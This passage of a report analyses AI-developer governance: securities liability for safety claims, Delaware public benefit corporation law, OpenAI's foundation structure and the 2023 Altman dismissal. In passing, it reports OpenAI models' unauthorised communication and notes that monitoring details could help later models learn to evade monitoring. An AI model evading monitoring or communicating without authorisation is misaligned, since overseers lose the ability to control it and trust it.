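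Damages per share are roughly

(price paid, up to the offer price) − (price when sold, or value when the lawsuit began)

Suppose Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because its S-1 had concealed a safety failure. Someone who paid the offer price of $83 could claim $23 a share. Someone who paid $111.50 at the first trade would have lost $51.50 a share but could claim only the same $23. Across the 1.13 billion shares in the public offering, the maximum claim would be about $26 billion, less any part of the fall that the defendants could prove had other causes.

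People who bought on the exchange face another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that Section 11 covers only shares issued under the registration statement in question. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. If those shares were issued outside the registration statement, as staff shares usually are, an exchange buyer may be unable to prove that their own shares were issued under it. Investors who received shares in the offering would not have this problem.

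Shareholders mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5 to challenge statements made outside a prospectus. The rule covers blog posts, interviews and safety reports as well as formal filings, but shareholders must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their loss.

### Whether a safety claim can be securities fraud

The SEC can penalize a company for misleading investors about safety, and the clearest precedent involves aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC, which has no power to punish a company for building an unsafe aircraft, alleged that Boeing already knew of a continuing safety problem with the plane's flight-control software and had misled investors about the danger. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle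 the case, without admitting the allegations.

An AI developer's legal liability for a safety statement depends on the statement's wording. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "we are committed to safety" as too vague to mislead anyone. A claim that a model passed a particular test is a statement of fact, and a false one could be fraud. Anthropic's judgement that the risk from Mythos Preview was "very low" falls between the two because it is an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court decision on Section 11, an opinion in a prospectus can create liability if the company did not really hold it, or if the company left out facts about its basis that made it misleading. A developer that published such an opinion after ignoring its own testers' objections could be liable.

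The American securities cases about AI in 2025 mostly concerned claims about what the AI could do. In April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand. In June, Apple shareholders sued over the company's statements about how soon a more capable Siri would arrive.

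A case against Tesla is more directly about safety. Shareholders sued the company and Elon Musk in August 2025 for allegedly concealing how dangerous Tesla's self-driving cars were, after the cars broke traffic rules during their first public trial in Austin and the share price fell. A judge had dismissed an earlier suit over Tesla's self-driving claims in 2024, partly because the shareholders had not shown that Musk knew the statements were false. Shareholders suing a frontier developer would probably also find such knowledge the hardest thing to prove, unless internal messages came to light.

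Lawsuits over safety itself may make such messages public. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over safety concerns in June 2026 (The Information, 2026). California's SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can enforce this without showing that any investor lost money, though the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue.

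### What a developer could not safely publish

Some safety information would cause harm if it were public. A full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen might help a terrorist do the same. A list of software flaws that a model has found is useful to criminals until someone fixes them. A detailed description of how a developer monitors its models could end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to evade the monitoring.

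Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports if publishing it would make misuse more likely, or if the text is commercially sensitive and the company thinks the public benefit would not justify publication. The second reason is much easier to abuse, because the company has a financial interest in the decision and readers can't tell whether a redaction hides an embarrassing result or instructions for making a weapon. A Stress-Testing Team can see the redacted text, but its members work for Anthropic.

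Akerlof's point about licences suggests a partial solution. An independent body could examine the full evidence and publish only its conclusion, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release. But the institute had no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

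A developer could at least publish who tested each model, how long the testers had, and whether they finished before its release, since none of this would help anyone build a weapon.

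## What directors owe shareholders, and what public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines how far their directors may put safety ahead of profit. Directors are fiduciaries, people the law trusts to look after the interests of others. They owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before making decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to use their position for their own ends.

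### Safety spending in an ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary company must try to maximise its long-term value for shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P* (Cook, 2026), a ruling by Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, restates this duty before discussing public benefit corporations (PBCs).

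Courts enforce this duty loosely. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The judge then upholds any decision that has a rational business purpose. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder usually has to show that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, didn't know enough about it, or acted in bad faith.

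Safety spending easily passes this test. A developer that spends $5 billion on testing its models can argue that a serious accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits and regulation, and no judge would check whether those risks justify the amount spent.

The reasoning has a limit, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion could delay a model at a cost of $50 billion, and the delay would remove a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would do $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm avoided is $200 billion, so the delay is well worth it for the world. But the shareholders' expected loss from the catastrophe is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion, which is less than a third of what the delay would cost them.

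Many shareholders also own the rest of the market and would bear some of the $20 trillion, but that doesn't help the directors much. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a case about Meta, the Court of Chancery held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. The board in the example would have to point to a gain to the company itself, such as a better reputation, which a court would probably accept.

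### Where the freedom ends

The Delaware courts marked a limit in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist, a website that carries most classified advertisements free, had two main owners, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster. eBay had bought 28.4% of it in 2004 and later launched a competing site. The two owners responded with three measures:

- They issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just below the level that could guarantee it a board seat.
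- They staggered the elections for directors, which also kept eBay from choosing one alone.
- They adopted a poison pill, a plan that lets other shareholders buy new shares almost for nothing if somebody acquires more than a set amount. It made eBay's stake hard to sell as a single block.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered elections stand. The judge admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money, they couldn't use a pill to defend a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly seeks not to maximize the economic value" of the company.

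eBay had not asked the court to make craigslist charge for its advertisements, and the court didn't do so. It said that it would not question rational judgments about how higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture ultimately help shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they had taken a drastic step against another shareholder and made no serious attempt to show that it would ever pay.

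The directors of an ordinary AI developer therefore have a strong reason to justify safety work as good for long-term value, whether or not that is their real motive. Outsiders learn little from such a justification about what the directors would do if safety work were clearly unprofitable.

### Selling the company, and the case of Twitter

Directors have much less freedom when they sell control of the company. Under *Revlon* (1986), they must then seek the best price reasonably available, and a court will examine whether they acted reasonably instead of deferring to them. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware whom Cook quotes, wrote that a board in this position can't consider which bidder would treat employees, customers or society best. An AI developer that is an ordinary corporation could not, for the public's sake, accept a lower cash offer from the more careful of two buyers.

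Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 after offering $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the price was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they considered Musk the wrong person to moderate public debate.

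A high offer doesn't by itself oblige a board to sell. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let Airgas's board keep a poison pill in place against an offer the directors sincerely thought too low. Twitter's directors could also have argued that Musk's offer was too low, but that would have been hard to sustain because their own advisers had called the price fair. They could not lawfully have refused just because they feared what Musk would do to public debate.

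Musk tried to back out that July, after technology shares had fallen, and the directors sued to make him complete the purchase. In September, shareholders approved the sale with about 98.6% of the votes cast.

If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have openly rejected Musk's offer on public-interest grounds. But shareholders, having just lost a large premium, could still have voted them out.

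### What the Delaware statute requires

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's certificate of incorporation, or charter, must name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be a good effect, or a reduction in a bad one, on anyone except shareholders in their role as shareholders. Directors must balance this benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects.

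In the example of the delayed model, PBC directors may consider all $200 billion of expected harm to the world, not just the $15 billion that would fall on shareholders. They can also say publicly that they are doing so, which Newmark and Buckmaster could not safely do.

The statute also sets the standard courts use to judge the balance. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Lawyers call such a provision a safe harbour. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes it as a business judgment rule written into statute.

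Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, so a director with a billion dollars of stock can still count as "disinterested" when voting on whether to delay a profitable model.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. A developer whose objective was to test every model before release could report complete success whatever the tests found.

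### Who may sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Under the PBC statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A person harmed by an AI system can still sue under ordinary liability law, but can't ask a court to make Anthropic's directors honour their charter. The statute also gives the state's attorney general no role, although attorneys general supervise charities such as the foundation that controls OpenAI.

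The shareholders who sue must own enough stock between them. In a private company the threshold is 2% of the shares. In a listed company it is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83,

$2,000,000 / $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

About 16,500 shares would be enough at the 3 December closing price of $121.04. A hundred people with $20,000 each could meet the test together, and some employees could meet it on their own.

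Going public greatly lowered this threshold for Anthropic's shareholders. Two per cent of the company's 13.3 billion shares would cost about $22 billion at the offer price. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it is worth about $17 billion at its $852 billion valuation, so only a handful of its investors could bring a case without joining others.

### The first case

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) until July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created them. The first decision, *Drakes Landing*, concerned MPower, a company that lends to international students.

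MPower needed $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025 to meet the terms of its debts. Two lenders, who already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered $20 million the day before the deadline. In return they wanted to convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares, which would raise their stake to about 85%. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

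Holders of nearly 30% of the shares sued and lost. Cook ruled that PBC directors don't have to get the highest price when they sell control, because that requirement would contradict their duty to balance. In their complaint, the shareholders alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerned just one of the three interests directors must balance. They later argued that the directors had not balanced anything, but they had left this out of their complaint and had no facts to support it. They also failed to show that the deal was so bad that nobody sensible would approve it, which would have required MPower to receive practically nothing in return.

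In Cook, the court left open whether judges should review PBC directors' decisions to sell control more closely, by asking whether the directors balanced the competing interests reasonably. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) notes that the safe harbour also blocked the claim that the lenders had helped the directors breach their duties. The safe harbour may therefore also protect a buyer who takes over a PBC.

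### Whether the status protects a safety mission

The argument that PBC status protects safety depends on five claims:

1. The law would sometimes force an ordinary company's directors to put returns ahead of safety.
2. PBC status removes that compulsion.
3. PBC status makes directors give safety serious weight.
4. Shareholders will take directors to court if they don't.
5. The company will still be a PBC when safety becomes expensive.

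The law sometimes requires an ordinary board to put shareholders' financial interests first, mainly when it sells the company or openly gives up on making money for them. In everyday decisions about testing and release dates, the business judgment rule already gives directors of an ordinary developer nearly as much discretion as directors of a PBC. Even the rule about sales has become harder to enforce. Greco and Guarnera note that a 2025 change to Delaware law may protect any sale that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence.

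*Drakes Landing* settles most of the second claim. PBC directors may accept a lower price for the sake of the mission. This could matter a great deal for an AI developer, because a sale might give a careless buyer control of its most capable models. Anthropic has 13.3 billion shares, so turning down an extra $10 a share would cost its shareholders $133 billion, but the directors could probably defend the decision.

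### How much weight safety gets

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) says PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it wrote only that the form made balancing "legally permissible" and gave the board "legal latitude". Both descriptions are defensible, because the statute requires balancing but doesn't rank the interests, so a board that gave safety very little weight could say it had balanced them.

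Anthropic's stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is broad enough to support opposite decisions. A director who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead could cite it in favour of releasing a risky model before a rival does, while another director could cite it in favour of waiting. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley really believe their work is good for humanity. If so, they may overlook conflicts between mission and profit.

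The company can also change the wording of its stated public benefit. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with the long-term benefit of humanity. That change looks harmless, and perhaps even better for safety, but a future change might be harmful.

The listed PBCs offer little evidence of what happens when the mission is expensive. ABC News names Warby Parker, which sells glasses, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. Their missions fit comfortably with their businesses:

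- Veeva's purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. Almost any successful software company could claim as much.
- Warby Parker distributes a pair of glasses to someone in need for every pair it sells, which is also good marketing.
- Lemonade gives part of its leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose. In 2021 that came to about $2.3 million, just under 2% of its revenue.

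Veeva at least shows that shareholders will accept PBC status. It listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021 with the support of about 99% of the votes cast. ABC News reports that shareholders generally dislike PBC status because it gives the board more power. Veeva's shareholders evidently didn't expect the change to cost them much, and given Veeva's purpose, they were probably right. None of these companies has faced anything like a choice between releasing its main product and preventing a disaster.

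### Whether anybody would enforce it

No court appears to have ordered a Delaware PBC to give its mission more weight. In the MPower case, shareholders complained about lost money, and the company's mission of helping students hardly came up.

The lack of lawsuits could mean that boards balance well, or that these suits are nearly impossible to win and unprofitable even when won. Delaware companies can free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the PBC statute, failing to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless there is a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A successful shareholder might therefore get a court order but no money, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages would have little reason to take the case.

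Shareholders who sue also have trouble getting evidence. Cook faulted MPower's shareholders for not using their right to inspect company records before suing. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited that right to formal documents such as board minutes. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests, so a board that follows this advice will have a record of balancing them regardless of what it decides.

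Anthropic's low threshold for suing could still be useful, because shareholders who care about safety could meet it, and the threat of a suit might make directors think harder and keep better records. But investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety can use the same right. The safe harbour would protect the directors in both cases, so public benefit status does much more to protect directors who want to be careful than to constrain those who don't.

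Anthropic reached a similar view of the form's limits, noting that PBC status leaves directors accountable only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic, treats the PBC form as a first step and the trust as the company's main innovation.

### Whether the status would last

Delaware used to make PBC status harder to change. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a corporation to get the approval of two thirds of its voting stock to become a PBC or to stop being one. The state dropped these rules in 2020. Now the board has to propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock have to approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

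Public shareholders at Anthropic therefore can't remove its public benefit status by themselves or prevent its removal. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, which is enough to pass an ordinary amendment once the board proposes it. A trust elects most of the board, so keeping the status depends on the trust and the founders.

A company can give up the status quietly. When Musk's xAI did so, the press took more than a year to notice. xAI started in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, with a commitment to a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is stricter than anything in Delaware's statute. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In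 Nevada* cites state records and reports that xAI ended the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly betraying its mission. xAI also announced a $6 billion funding round that month, though there is no evidence that investors had asked for the change.

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking the legal protection of a more independent structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. One proposal resembled a nonprofit. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Alphabet had ended the talks without agreeing, reasoning that such a structure made little sense after it had put in so much money. DeepMind's accounts show that in 2019 the lab lost £477 million and Alphabet's group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

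DeepMind has continued to do safety research inside an ordinary company, as the business judgment rule allows, but Alphabet can decide how much of it to do and what to release. DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate their independence after selling the company, when they no longer had the votes to insist on it. The talks ended in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put the combined group to work on its commercial models.

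## OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation in control of a company

OpenAI's founders made it independent from the start by setting it up as a nonprofit, whereas DeepMind's founders asked for independence after selling their company. The nonprofit has always controlled OpenAI's business. It is a mission guardian, a body that holds control rights to protect a company's stated purpose. Its directors have used their strongest power once, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within a week, he was back and most of the directors had agreed to leave.

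### The charity and the capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt charity. Its goal was to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The directors chose their own successors, as is common at nonprofits, so no outsider could vote them out. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes what happened when donations were no longer enough.

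In 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary, which could take money from investors. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year and later committed up to $13 billion. The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, meaning that investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their money. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any further profit on their share would go to the nonprofit.

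Investors had no say in choosing the directors. OpenAI also warned each investor that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board consisted of three OpenAI employees (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley). At noon, Sutskever and the outsiders told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, the chairman, resigned in protest.

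The four directors had the legal power to do this because they were a majority of the board, the board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors' only obligation was to the mission. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told them that their duty could not be to let the company die, one replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That answer was at least defensible under the terms investors had accepted in 2019.

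Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, but Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors privately pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The board refused, and on 19 November it named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

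The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The board gave in on 22 November. D'Angelo was the only one of the six who kept a seat. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

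### Why the board lost

The directors had legal control of OpenAI, but its value depended on employees who were free to leave. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have been left with models and contracts and almost nobody to work on them. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable because they would not have had to look for new jobs. Investors could not outvote the board, but the threat put enough pressure on it that they did not need to.

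Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was planning a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. The board gave employees little reason to accept such a large loss, since it never explained in public what Altman had been less than candid about. A better explanation might not have kept the directors in their seats.

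Safety may not have been the main reason for Altman's dismissal. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had caused it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, which is weaker evidence than a full report would be. Fried and Reiter think safety played some part, citing press reports that some directors thought Altman was turning research into products too quickly.

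The two explanations overlap. The directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and a board can't supervise safety if it doesn't know what the company is releasing. Still, if the review is right, the crisis tested whether a mission guardian could remove a chief executive it didn't trust. No guardian at a frontier developer has yet fought publicly over whether to stop a dangerous model.

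### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove the profit cap and turn the nonprofit into a large shareholder without control. SoftBank had made some of its funding conditional on removing the cap. But the nonprofit could not give up control without approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

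The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a PBC with no cap on profits, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%.

New funding rounds have probably diluted the foundation's stake since then, as they did Microsoft's, which was down to about 25% by June 2026. Both hold the same type of stock, so if neither bought nor sold any, the foundation now has about

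26% × 25 / 27 ≈ 24%

At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, that would be worth about $205 billion.

Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As a simplified example, suppose the caps for all investors and staff had totaled $1 trillion, and the nonprofit had been entitled to everything above that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but a 26% stake would give it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but the stake would give it only $1.3 trillion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

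The foundation therefore gave up part of what it would receive if OpenAI became enormously successful, in return for more money in ordinary circumstances. It also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A tenfold rise from the starting valuation of about $500 billion would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant", so outsiders can't calculate how much of the lost upside it would restore.

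### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general attached conditions to their agreement not to oppose the deal, and OpenAI wrote several of them into the company's charter. Fried and Reiter set out the main protections:

- The foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time.
- On safety and security, the company's directors "must solely consider the Mission". They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account at all.
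- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The foundation can veto changes to the company's public benefit and certain major transactions.

The rule on safety and security goes much further than the balancing that PBC law requires, and it may cover many decisions. The attorneys general define safety and security issues to include everything the committee does, so once the committee acts on a matter, the company's directors cannot consider profit in that matter.

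The foundation has most of the votes for directors as long as it keeps at least one share of a special class, no matter how much of the company it owns. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period if holders of two thirds of their votes agree, but the foundation then picks the replacements. Fried and Reiter reasonably conclude that this right gives those shareholders little power.

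If the foundation neglects the mission, the attorneys general can in principle intervene. Unlike in 2023, the two states have set out in advance what they expect of the board. But both attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and Fried and Reiter doubt that they would have the will, the means or the political influence to challenge OpenAI.

### Whether the committee would stop a release

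Most of the foundation directors who supervise the company also sit on the company's board. At the time of the recapitalisation, the foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them served on both boards. A director who had supported a product as a member of the company's board would then have to judge it again for the foundation.

The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He sits only on the foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that a second foundation director would take the same position within a year. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to its board, and he is also a non-voting observer at the company. Christiano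 probably understands the risks better than almost anyone else who could have taken the seat, but he and Kolter cannot outvote the foundation's other directors.

Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she worries about the shared directors, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits that campaigned over the restructuring, is harsher. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, he asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

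OpenAI's usual procedure for releasing models also gives the committee a secondary role. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but if the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead.

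The committee can overrule Altman only if it hears about a problem in time, and it depends on OpenAI's staff for that. In 2026 the company failed to pass news of its models' unauthorised communication up to senior staff, and the committee is unlikely to hear about a problem that managers don't know about. The committee would also have to be willing to fight the chief executive. Its members may be reluctant to do so because, when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

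### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business.

The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May.

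Musk said he would appeal against what he called a "calendar technicality". He has a point, because the jury answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on his allegations, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports. But his appeal seems unlikely to succeed. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

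The ruling removed a threat to OpenAI's structure and to its plans to go public, but it did not settle whether the people running a charity may turn its work into a source of unlimited profit for investors. Other donors who sued would face similar time limits, and charity law mostly leaves such questions to the attorneys general, who have already accepted the deal.

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

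Fried and Reiter argue that guardians like OpenAI's are dangerous to investors because investors cannot remove them and the guardians lose none of their own money when they make an expensive mistake. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company with a similar arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

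When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give an independent board responsibility for the brand's integrity and social mission. Nine of the board's 11 members chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them, but Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private. In one of these, the board says, it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008.

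In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law barred the licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel, as Unilever wanted, and the independent board objected to this statement. Several US states then sold their holdings in Unilever, and the licensee sued.

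Unilever settled in 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories, which was the opposite of what the board wanted. The board sued Unilever twice. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner then imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned. Former directors are challenging those changes in court.

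Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors endangered investors' money by dismissing Altman, but he got his job back, while most of the directors lost theirs. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter count both among the company's more safety-minded researchers and think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

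Their evidence for the harm to investors is weaker than it first appears. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short period around the 2021 announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about that time. The states' sales came to almost $1 billion (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*), less than 1% of Unilever's value. The decision of Unilever's chief executive to retire also came after a failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer-health business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

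OpenAI's investors faced a serious risk for several days, but the company's valuation has risen roughly tenfold since the share sale planned in 2023. It is hard to know how safe OpenAI would be if the board had never acted, since some of the people who left might have left anyway.

The Ben & Jerry's case also supports a nearly opposite conclusion, that the independent board had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the company's structure left its mission exposed to a parent company that nobody could restrain. The board could announce a decision, but Unilever owned the assets and could give them to the licensee.

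Both readings fit the facts. At OpenAI, as at Ben & Jerry's, the guardians had enough power to start a confrontation but not enough to win it. Unilever could defeat the Ben & Jerry's board by transferring assets, and OpenAI's employees could defeat theirs by leaving. This suggests that a stronger guardian might have done less damage to its own mission, although guardians can still harm investors.

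### Foundations that want the money

Fried and Reiter don't think OpenAI's investors should be reassured by the success of many well-known companies controlled by foundations. A trust that funds a school controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation that funds medical research controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Both need their companies to make money, so their interests mostly match those of the other shareholders. OpenAI's foundation exists to make sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can) benefits everybody, which might require it to stop the company from doing something profitable.

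The foundation's finances make it more like Hershey's trust than its legal purpose suggests. It owns perhaps $205 billion of OpenAI stock, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the foundation will begin with a $25 billion commitment to areas that include health and curing diseases. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on such causes. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that this may make directors less willing to sacrifice profit. They don't expect another crisis like 2023's soon, partly because OpenAI now has strong competitors that could carry on if it paused, so a pause would do less good. But they expect the risk to grow over several decades, since nobody can predict who the directors will be.

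### Whether a removable guardian is better

Fried and Reiter prefer that a large majority of shareholders be able to dismiss the guardian, as at Anthropic. They call this a kill switch. Fried told Gioino that guardians who know they can lose their positions will push a company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

A guardian matters most when shareholders strongly disagree with it, but shareholders who are angry enough about a delayed model can remove the guardian and release the model. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes a guardian less able to protect its mission. They expect shareholders to leave the guardian in place when humanity is really at risk, because they either agree with it or fear public criticism.

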